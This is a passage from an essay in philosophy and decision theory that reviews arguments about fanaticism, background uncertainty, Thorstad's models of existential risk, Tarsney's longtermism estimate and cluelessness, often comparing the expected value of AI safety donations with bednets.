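Wilkinson's next argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every prize in both is multiplied by the same number. The formula above violates this principle. It ranks a 1% chance of saving a million lives above saving one life for sure, but when every prize is made a thousand times larger, it ranks saving 1,000 lives for sure far above a 1% chance of saving a billion.

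An opponent of fanaticism who keeps Scale Independence has a different problem. She thinks that at some tiny probability, no prize is better than a sure good such as saving one life. She must then say the same of smaller sure goods, such as one happy day or even one happy second. If a big enough prize at that probability were better than the happy day, she could multiply the values of both options until the day was worth as much as a life. By Scale Independence, the gamble would still be better, which contradicts her view about saving a life.

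If the probability rises from that tiny value towards certainty in very fine steps, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise a chain of small improvements would lead from the sure good to a prize at the tiny probability, as in the argument about millions of steps. An astronomical number of lives at the lower probability would be no better than one happy second at the imperceptibly higher one. Probability discounting has this result at its threshold.

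Rejecting Scale Independence seems the better way to avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson objects that one more unit of value is by definition always worth one unit. That is true of outcomes, but Scale Independence is about gambles. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, expected utility theory allows utility to level off even where value doesn't. Someone can therefore believe that the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first and still become more cautious as the stakes rise. Wilkinson's stronger point is that the total view, as he understands it, provides no unit for measuring how high the stakes are, so a cautious person must get one from elsewhere. A human life is a natural choice, but it doesn't explain why caution should set in at a thousand lives and not at a billion.

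### Ancient Egypt

On the average view in population ethics, an outcome is better if the people in it have higher average welfare. An old objection is that whether it is good to have a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem. With a ceiling on utility, what one should choose already depends on how many other people exist, including the ancient Egyptians.

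To avoid this, an opponent of fanaticism can accept Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes how options rank. But her ranking can still depend on how uncertain she is about the past. The proof uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Very few critics of expected value theory reject this principle.

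Neither a sure value of 1 nor a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion dominates the other, because the sure thing is likelier to reach 1 and the gamble is likelier to reach a trillion. On the total view, however, an outcome's value is that of the whole world, including everything the choice can't affect. Suppose the chooser's uncertainty about the value of that background follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than the normal curve. Its scale is one billion, so there is a 50% chance that the background value is within a billion of its central value.

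Consider the chance that the whole world reaches exactly that central value or better. The sure 1 makes a difference only if the background falls short by no more than 1, which has a probability of about 0.32 in a billion. The gamble makes a difference if the background falls short by anything up to a trillion and the gamble pays off. The background has about a 50% chance of falling short in this way, so the probability of both is about 0.5 in a billion. The gamble is therefore likelier to bring the world up to the central value. The same is true at every other level:

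| Level the whole world must reach | Chance that the sure 1 makes the difference | Chance that the gamble makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A billion above the centre | 0.16 in a billion | 0.75 in a billion |
| The centre | 0.32 in a billion | 0.50 in a billion |
| A billion below the centre | 0.16 in a billion | 0.25 in a billion |
| Ten billion below the centre | 0.003 in a billion | 0.03 in a billion |

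So the gamble dominates, and showing this doesn't require calculating an expected value. For a sure value v and a chance ε of winning, the result holds for any Cauchy background distribution with a scale of at least v/ε, provided the prize is large enough. It depends on the distribution's fat tails. If the background were normally distributed, then when it fell short of a very low level it would almost always do so narrowly, and the sure value would be more likely than the gamble to make up the shortfall.

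A person who would turn down the gamble if she knew all about ancient Egypt must therefore accept it if she is uncertain enough, even though her choice can't affect Egypt. Wilkinson finds this absurd. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019), which works out how background uncertainty produces dominance, treats this effect of background uncertainty as an advantage. Tarsney proposes that stochastic dominance might be the whole theory of rational choice under uncertainty. People with background uncertainty would then have to take many ordinary good bets, but could still decline gambles that depend on minute enough probabilities, because those become dominant only under much wider uncertainty.

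Opponents of fanaticism may have to accept gambles at longer odds than they would like. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is enough to make many one-in-a-billion gambles compulsory, and probably some at longer odds. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $100,000 spent on AI safety has about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. But Dyson's Wager has odds of one in 10^100, and the Cauchy distribution would need a scale of roughly 10^100 lives to make that gamble compulsory.

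### Distant galaxies and the Indus Valley

Beckstead and Thomas give a related example that doesn't need unusual distributions. Suppose that, with probability p, n happy people will exist in a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect. Someone here can either create n people with a tiny probability q, in an event in which the distant galaxy is empty, or create N people with probability p, in exactly the event in which the distant galaxy is inhabited. Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. Creating N people then looks far better. But if we count both galaxies, she is choosing between n people with probability p + q and n + N people with probability p. A timid theory will imply, for some such numbers, that the much larger population isn't worth the slightly lower probability.

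In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) attributes the force of this example to Separability, the principle that if what happens far away is the same for both options, it makes no difference to which is better. He then shows that Separability contradicts stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

1. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes, so it creates 2^n lives if the first heads comes on toss n. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds as W, but each prize is one life smaller, so W dominates both.
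2. By Separability, W here together with W in a distant galaxy is better than X here together with Y there.
3. X and Y can use the same tosses as W, plus one bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the right odds.
4. Together, X and Y now always create exactly twice as many lives as W, which is what the two copies of W create. So the two copies of W can't be better.

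Fanatics who accept stochastic dominance therefore have to give up Separability too, unless they deny that extra lives in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another. A version of Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent and does support fanaticism, but Russell doubts that we should trust it much when the general idea behind it has failed.

Wilkinson's final argument, which he considers his strongest, concerns the Indus Valley civilisation of about 3300 to 1300 BCE, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism is so uncertain about how much value this civilisation contained that, by stochastic dominance, she must rank the gamble above the sure good. Years of digging could remove her uncertainty, and whatever the diggers found, by Background Independence she would no longer rank the gamble higher. She knows this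 in advance, but she must still prefer the gamble until the digging is finished.

Russell replies that fanatics are in the same position. If fanaticism is true, there can be a version of the St Petersburg game in which the prizes grow so fast that a 1/2^n chance of the nth prize is always better than the previous prize for sure. The game is then better than any prize it can give. If a fanatic can choose between two independent games of this kind, and the second has slightly better prizes, she prefers the second. But once she learns which prize she has won, she would rather have the first game, which is still unplayed. She knew this would happen whatever the result. She cannot dismiss the example because it involves infinitely many outcomes, since Wilkinson's argument also relies on a distribution with infinitely many.

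Russell and Yoaav Isaacs call gambles of this kind improper and use them to argue against unbounded utility. Someone with bounded utility never faces this reversal, but either known facts about Egypt affect her choices or, past a certain point, no improvement in one galaxy can make up for a large loss in another. Zachary Goodsell, however, has constructed a consistent theory that allows unbounded utility and keeps much of expected utility theory. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, but his reply seems to defeat the Indus Valley argument, because a pattern of preference that fanatics share can't be a reason to become a fanatic.

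### Refusing without a rule

Rejecting fanaticism doesn't commit anyone to the opposite rule, that people must always refuse such gambles. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that this rule can't be right in general. Real choices about extinction rarely include an option with a certain outcome, because humanity has some chance of surviving either way and a donation shifts that chance slightly. A thorough opponent of fanaticism would have to prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever was at stake.

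Suppose someone always prefers one extra unit of value for sure to a one-in-1,000 shift in probability from a terrible outcome to a wonderful one. There are 1,000 equally likely cases, and she will have 1,001 units in each. A trader offers to add one unit in every case if she gives up 1,001 units in the first case. She agrees, since the loss has only a one-in-1,000 chance of affecting her. The trader then makes the same offer for each of the other cases in turn, and she agrees every time. She ends up with 1,000 units for certain instead of the 1,001 she started with.

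People who put a ceiling on utility avoid this trap, as do those who ignore only the very best and very worst outcomes of each gamble, up to some small total probability. But they avoid it because they do accept some tiny shifts in probability. As with the simplest version of discounting, a small cut in a substantial risk of extinction still counts in full. A ceiling on utility can even favour reducing the risk, because if humanity will probably survive and flourish, a sure benefit will probably go to a world already near the ceiling, where it adds almost nothing. Someone could therefore refuse Dyson's Wager and still work on preventing extinction.

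Tarsney concludes that those who dislike fanaticism should adopt a permissive view, on which people needn't prefer either the sure good or the long shot. On this view, the donor in Dyson's Wager may buy bednets, but a donor who funds the positronium research makes no mistake either. Many people who find fanaticism absurd will want to say that she is mistaken.

Moral uncertainty makes fanaticism harder to escape. Suppose a person divides her confidence among several moral theories, each with its own utility function. She ranks gambles by expected utility, and when all the theories agree on a ranking, she accepts it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions. If even one of those has no upper limit, neither does hers, so the slightest credence in a fanatical theory makes her a fanatic. The blog post *Fanaticism Dominates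 Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defends the same conclusion. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the conclusion may instead be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty this way. That seems right, because under this treatment a theory she is almost sure is false would determine her choices.

Beckstead suggested in his thesis that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that formal decision theory fails when the values are huge. Either position would let a donor choose the bednets in Dyson's Wager. But neither includes a rule for when to stop calculating, and Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives is already huge.

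## Whether effects on the far future last and can be foreseen

A donor with $100 may have no objection to relying on small probabilities and still doubt that the money can do much for the far future. In the talk *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves (2019) called one form of this doubt the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected effects of an act fade so fast that those in the near future outweigh all the rest. But the far future is much longer. If the near future is the next 1,000 years and humanity lasts a million, the average effect per year in the far future would have to be less than about a thousandth of that in the near future for the near future to matter more. Even so, Greaves said that on the days when she doubts longtermism, the washing-out hypothesis is the reason.

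Greaves and MacAskill reply that some effects don't fade because the world can enter a persistent state, one it will probably stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans are very unlikely to evolve twice. They argue that survival is persistent too, but that is easier to doubt, because humanity may avoid extinction this century and die out in the next.

### If the danger never ends

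*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) uses a model from the philosopher Toby Ord to show how much this matters. In the model, each century humanity survives has value v, each carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

1. Let V be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r humanity survives this century, gains v, and then faces the same prospects as before. So V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.
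2. Surviving this century is therefore worth v + V = v/r. If r is 20%, that is five centuries.
3. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r.
4. The gain is f × r × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because, when risk is higher, a given proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity then survives for less time. Cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point gains one twentieth of a century, or five years, whereas Bostrom calculated that one percentage point was worth 10 million years. Removing this century's risk altogether would gain one century. With a 20% risk per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would gain five ninths of a century.

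In their lowest estimate, Greaves and MacAskill assume that ten billion people live in each century and that $100 of AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If avoiding catastrophe adds five centuries, or 50 billion lives, the $100 saves 0.05 lives. This is far below their figure of 100 lives, but still twice the 0.025 lives that $100 of bednets saves.

A pessimist might also expect AI safety work to achieve more. The one-in-a-trillion figure assumes a 0.1% risk from AI. Someone else might put total risk at 20% because AI alone contributes 10%. They should then expect $100 to cut the risk from AI by the same proportion, which would lower it by one in ten billion and save five lives. In Thorstad's model, the benefits are far less than astronomical. Whether they still exceed those of bednets depends on how much of the risk from AI the money removes.

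### If the danger passes

Thorstad's pessimistic result depends on the risk staying high. Carl Sagan, and later Ord, suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and that the risk will become low if humanity survives it. Surviving this century would then be worth much more. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of two centuries and 0.1% in every century after that. Thorstad calculates that a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the gain is again only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the period ends.

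The table applies these assumptions to the $100, keeping the one-in-a-trillion cut in risk and the ten billion lives per century.

| Extinction risk | Expected lives saved by $100 of AI safety work |
|---|---|
| None after this century, for 10,000 centuries | 100 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% per century | 80 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% per century | 8 |
| 1% in every century | 1 |
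| 20% in every century | 0.05 |

Even the second row is far below Bostrom's figure. Reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years only if the risk after the two dangerous centuries fell to about one in 12 million per century.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, against one in six for existential risk as a whole. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies eventually spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. But in the model, the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and the result holds only if societies divide their spending optimally. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI might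 put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every risk. This omission is serious because such control is one of the few things that could make risk fall quickly and stay low.

The forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that longtermists don't need a permanent fall in risk to be likely, as long as its probability isn't close to zero. If there is a 1% chance that risk falls to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, that possibility alone makes a one-percentage-point cut in risk worth about 8,000 years. The reply works for anyone who maximises expected value, but it again makes the conclusion depend on a small chance of a very long future.

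Longtermists can also argue that later centuries will be worth more than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut in a constant 20% risk is worth as much as 4.5 centuries like the present one. If value grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation expanding through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 60 such centuries. At a constant risk of 0.2%, the figures rise to about 50,000 and 75 million, so growth helps the longtermist case most if risk is already low.

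The value at stake could also shrink if the population declines. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing else threatened humanity. With 30 billion lives at stake, $100 of AI safety work saves an expected 0.03 lives, about the same as $100 of bednets. But nobody can forecast birth rates thousands of years ahead, and even a 1% chance of 10^14 future lives raises the expected figure to about one life.

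### Tarsney's estimate

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, built a more detailed model and chose most of its inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. It compares two ways of spending $1 million. One funds public health programmes in poor countries and yields 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation will exist 1,000 years from now. Tarsney assumes that if humanity spent all its working time over the next 1,000 years on this goal, it could raise the probability by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that working time, so it raises the probability by p = 2 × 10^-14. Per dollar, this is 500,000 times less than Greaves and MacAskill assume.

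The expected benefit after the first 1,000 years is

p × ∫ (value per year at time t) × e^(−rt) dt.

Here r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit, such as a later extinction or the rise of a new intelligent species that would have taken humanity's place anyway. The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that no such event has happened by time t.

If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million people, the safety grant does more good than the health programmes when r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. The result is extremely sensitive to r, because a rate ten times lower gives civilisation about ten times as long to grow and a thousand times as much space to fill, so the benefit can rise 10,000-fold. If humanity never leaves Earth, the grant does more good only when r is below about one in a million per century,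 which is a very strict condition.

Thorstad objects that settlers wouldn't leave each new planet at once. If they spend 1,000 years filling each one before moving on to a star five light years away, r must be below about 0.145% per century even in the space-settlement model.

Tarsney reaches his main conclusion by allowing for uncertainty about all these figures. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a surviving humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance that r is no higher than one in a million per year. These two chances make the safety grant at least 47 times as good as the health programmes. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star can support 10^25 simulated people makes the grant about 160 billion times as good.

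The grant therefore has a much higher expected value, but perhaps only because of outcomes with a combined probability of 10^-18 or less. Tarsney thinks other reasonable estimates would put this probability at 10^-8 or more. So someone who accepts fanaticism has a strong case for preferring the grant, but someone who rejects it needs better estimates before deciding.

### When unknown effects don't cancel

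These models all assume that the money changes the risk in the intended direction. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) had already argued that people know almost nothing about the total consequences of what they do. Even a trivial act can change who meets whom and when they conceive a child, and so which people exist in every later generation. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Hitler. If an act's rightness depends on all its consequences, nobody can tell whether the bandit should have spared her.

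Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these effects cancel in expectation. Sparing a stranger might lead to a future tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit has no more reason to expect a tyrant from one choice than from the other. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness. The bandit can therefore act on the effects he can foresee.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect systematic effects in each direction but no clear way to weigh them. Distributing bednets is an example. Saving children may increase the population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population may produce more discoveries, but it may also do more environmental damage. These considerations are too specific for us to assume they cancel exactly.

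Work on extinction risk has the same problem. Thorstad notes that leading pessimists oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because people could also use the technology to steer asteroids towards Earth. AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make powerful systems useful sooner and so encourage companies to build them faster. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be "overly pessimistic" to think that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That answers Lenman's objection, which concerns unknown effects that have no particular connection with the purpose of the act. It is a weaker answer to complex cluelessness, because a donor may have specific reasons to fear that the work will backfire.

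### A range of probabilities

Some philosophers think evidence this poor doesn't support any exact probability. They represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, called imprecise credences, instead of a single function. On the usual interpretation, one act is better than another in expectation only if its expected value is higher under every function in the set.

Suppose a donor has a set of probability functions, and their estimates of the effect of $100 of AI safety work range from a one-in-a-trillion increase in extinction risk to a one-in-a-trillion decrease. With 10^14 lives at stake, the expected effect ranges from 100 lives lost to 100 saved. If $100 of bednets saves 0.025 lives and has no other effects, AI safety has the higher expected value on some functions and bednets on others, so the donor can't say that either is better.

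The two options aren't equally good, either. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But even if $100 of bednets saved 25 lives, a thousand times as many as they do, AI safety would still come out anywhere from 125 lives worse to 75 lives better. For the donor to prefer AI safety to the actual bednets, it would have to lower the risk by more than 2.5 × 10^-16 on every function. That is a tiny reduction, but AI safety raises the risk on some functions and lowers it on others.

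Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) applies this reasoning to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Donors who try to do the most good usually think the first is far better. Mogensen argues that they may be unable to say this once they count long-run effects. He considers a rule called maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected value on every probability function in the set. Under maximality, it may be permissible to give to either charity.

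Greaves and MacAskill deny that reasonable credences about AI safety vary this much. Some people object that even exact probabilities would be too arbitrary to support any conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a person can call a set of numbers unreasonable without having a watertight argument against it, and they consider the numbers that imply $100 of AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives unreasonable. They also think that no reasonable set of probability functions includes one that implies this figure, though they admit that this is less clear.

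Their argument is stronger against pessimism about the size of the benefit, where they have a 4,000-fold margin, than against doubt about whether the work does more good than harm. Someone who thinks AI safety work may speed up dangerous technology can reach a negative figure without using extreme numbers. The main weakness of the imprecise approach is that it has no agreed test for which functions belong in the set, and a single function that gives slightly too much weight to a backfire is enough to prevent any verdict.

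### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill also consider a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages. She would have known nothing about the benefits of the scientific and industrial revolutions, and might have tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. People today are probably just as unaware of something important.

They give three reasons why this doesn't undermine their calculations:

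- Failing to distinguish between possibilities is like lacking any other information, and a decision can be reasonable without it.
- A donor can include a catch-all category for every possibility she hasn't thought of.
- If there are better options that nobody has thought of, the best available option does even more good than they estimate.

The catch-all is hard to use in this case because the donor must include it in the calculation and also estimate how her choice affects what happens within it. When 10^14 lives are at stake, an unsuspected one-in-a-trillion change in the chance of survival matters as much as the intended benefit. Anthony DiGiovanni developed this kind of objection in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), a series of EA Forum posts. He argues that unawareness should make estimates of an act's total consequences so imprecise that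 concern for everyone's welfare gives no guidance on which option to choose.

Donors could respond by paying for research or by investing the money for later donors to use. Greaves and MacAskill point out that these options can help the far future even if no direct project does so yet. Intractability defeats their argument only if it is nearly certain that nobody will ever find a good enough project. But a medieval fund for improving the far future might well have paid for a crusade, and a donor today who is clueless about how later people will use the research or the money faces the original problem again.

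### Choosing anyway

Cluelessness doesn't show that bednets are the better choice, because Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.025 lives leaves out the long-run effects of bednets, which could be as large as those of AI safety work. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden give one reason to think so in a *Summary thread* about their population research (EA Forum, 2025). They argue that preventing extinction has a long-run advantage over preventing smaller disasters only if the population would at least partly recover from the smaller ones. If it never recovered, a disaster that killed 10% of people now would also remove 10% of everyone who would have lived later.

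Of three models of birth rates, only the Malthusian one, in which resources limit population, clearly predicts recovery after a pandemic that leaves buildings and machines intact. None predicts recovery after a disaster that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion.

If one death shrank the future population by the same proportion as today's population, saving 0.025 of a life would add about 300 lives to the 10^14 in the future, given that eight billion people are alive now. That is three times the figure for AI safety. But the effect might be close to zero if parents who lose a child have another, and it could be negative if a larger population made extinction more likely. A donor who cares equally about everyone who will ever live is therefore no less clueless about bednets than about AI safety.

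*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and a colleague, proposes, roughly, that a donor set aside the effects about which she is clueless and act on the rest. If she can foresee the effects on people alive now but not those on later generations, she compares the options by how they affect people alive now. This justifies preferring bednets to granting wishes, which maximality may not do.

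The difficulty is deciding how to group the effects. A donor who groups them by date might set aside everything after this century and choose bednets. A donor who groups them by cause might set aside unintended effects, keep the intended fall in extinction risk, and choose AI safety over bednets by 100 lives to 0.025. Grouping effects by the people they affect seems less arbitrary, since people are the ones who gain or lose, but the donor would still ignore most of what her choice may do.

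Setting aside effects on the far future also doesn't guarantee that bednets are the better choice. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, lowering its probability by one in a trillion saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third as many as $100 of bednets. If the risk from AI is 1–10%, as experts tended to say, the same proportional cut would save between 0.08 and 0.8 people now alive, more than bednets would. But if the donor can't tell whether the work makes a catastrophe in her own lifetime more or less likely, she must set that effect aside too and give the $100 to bednets.
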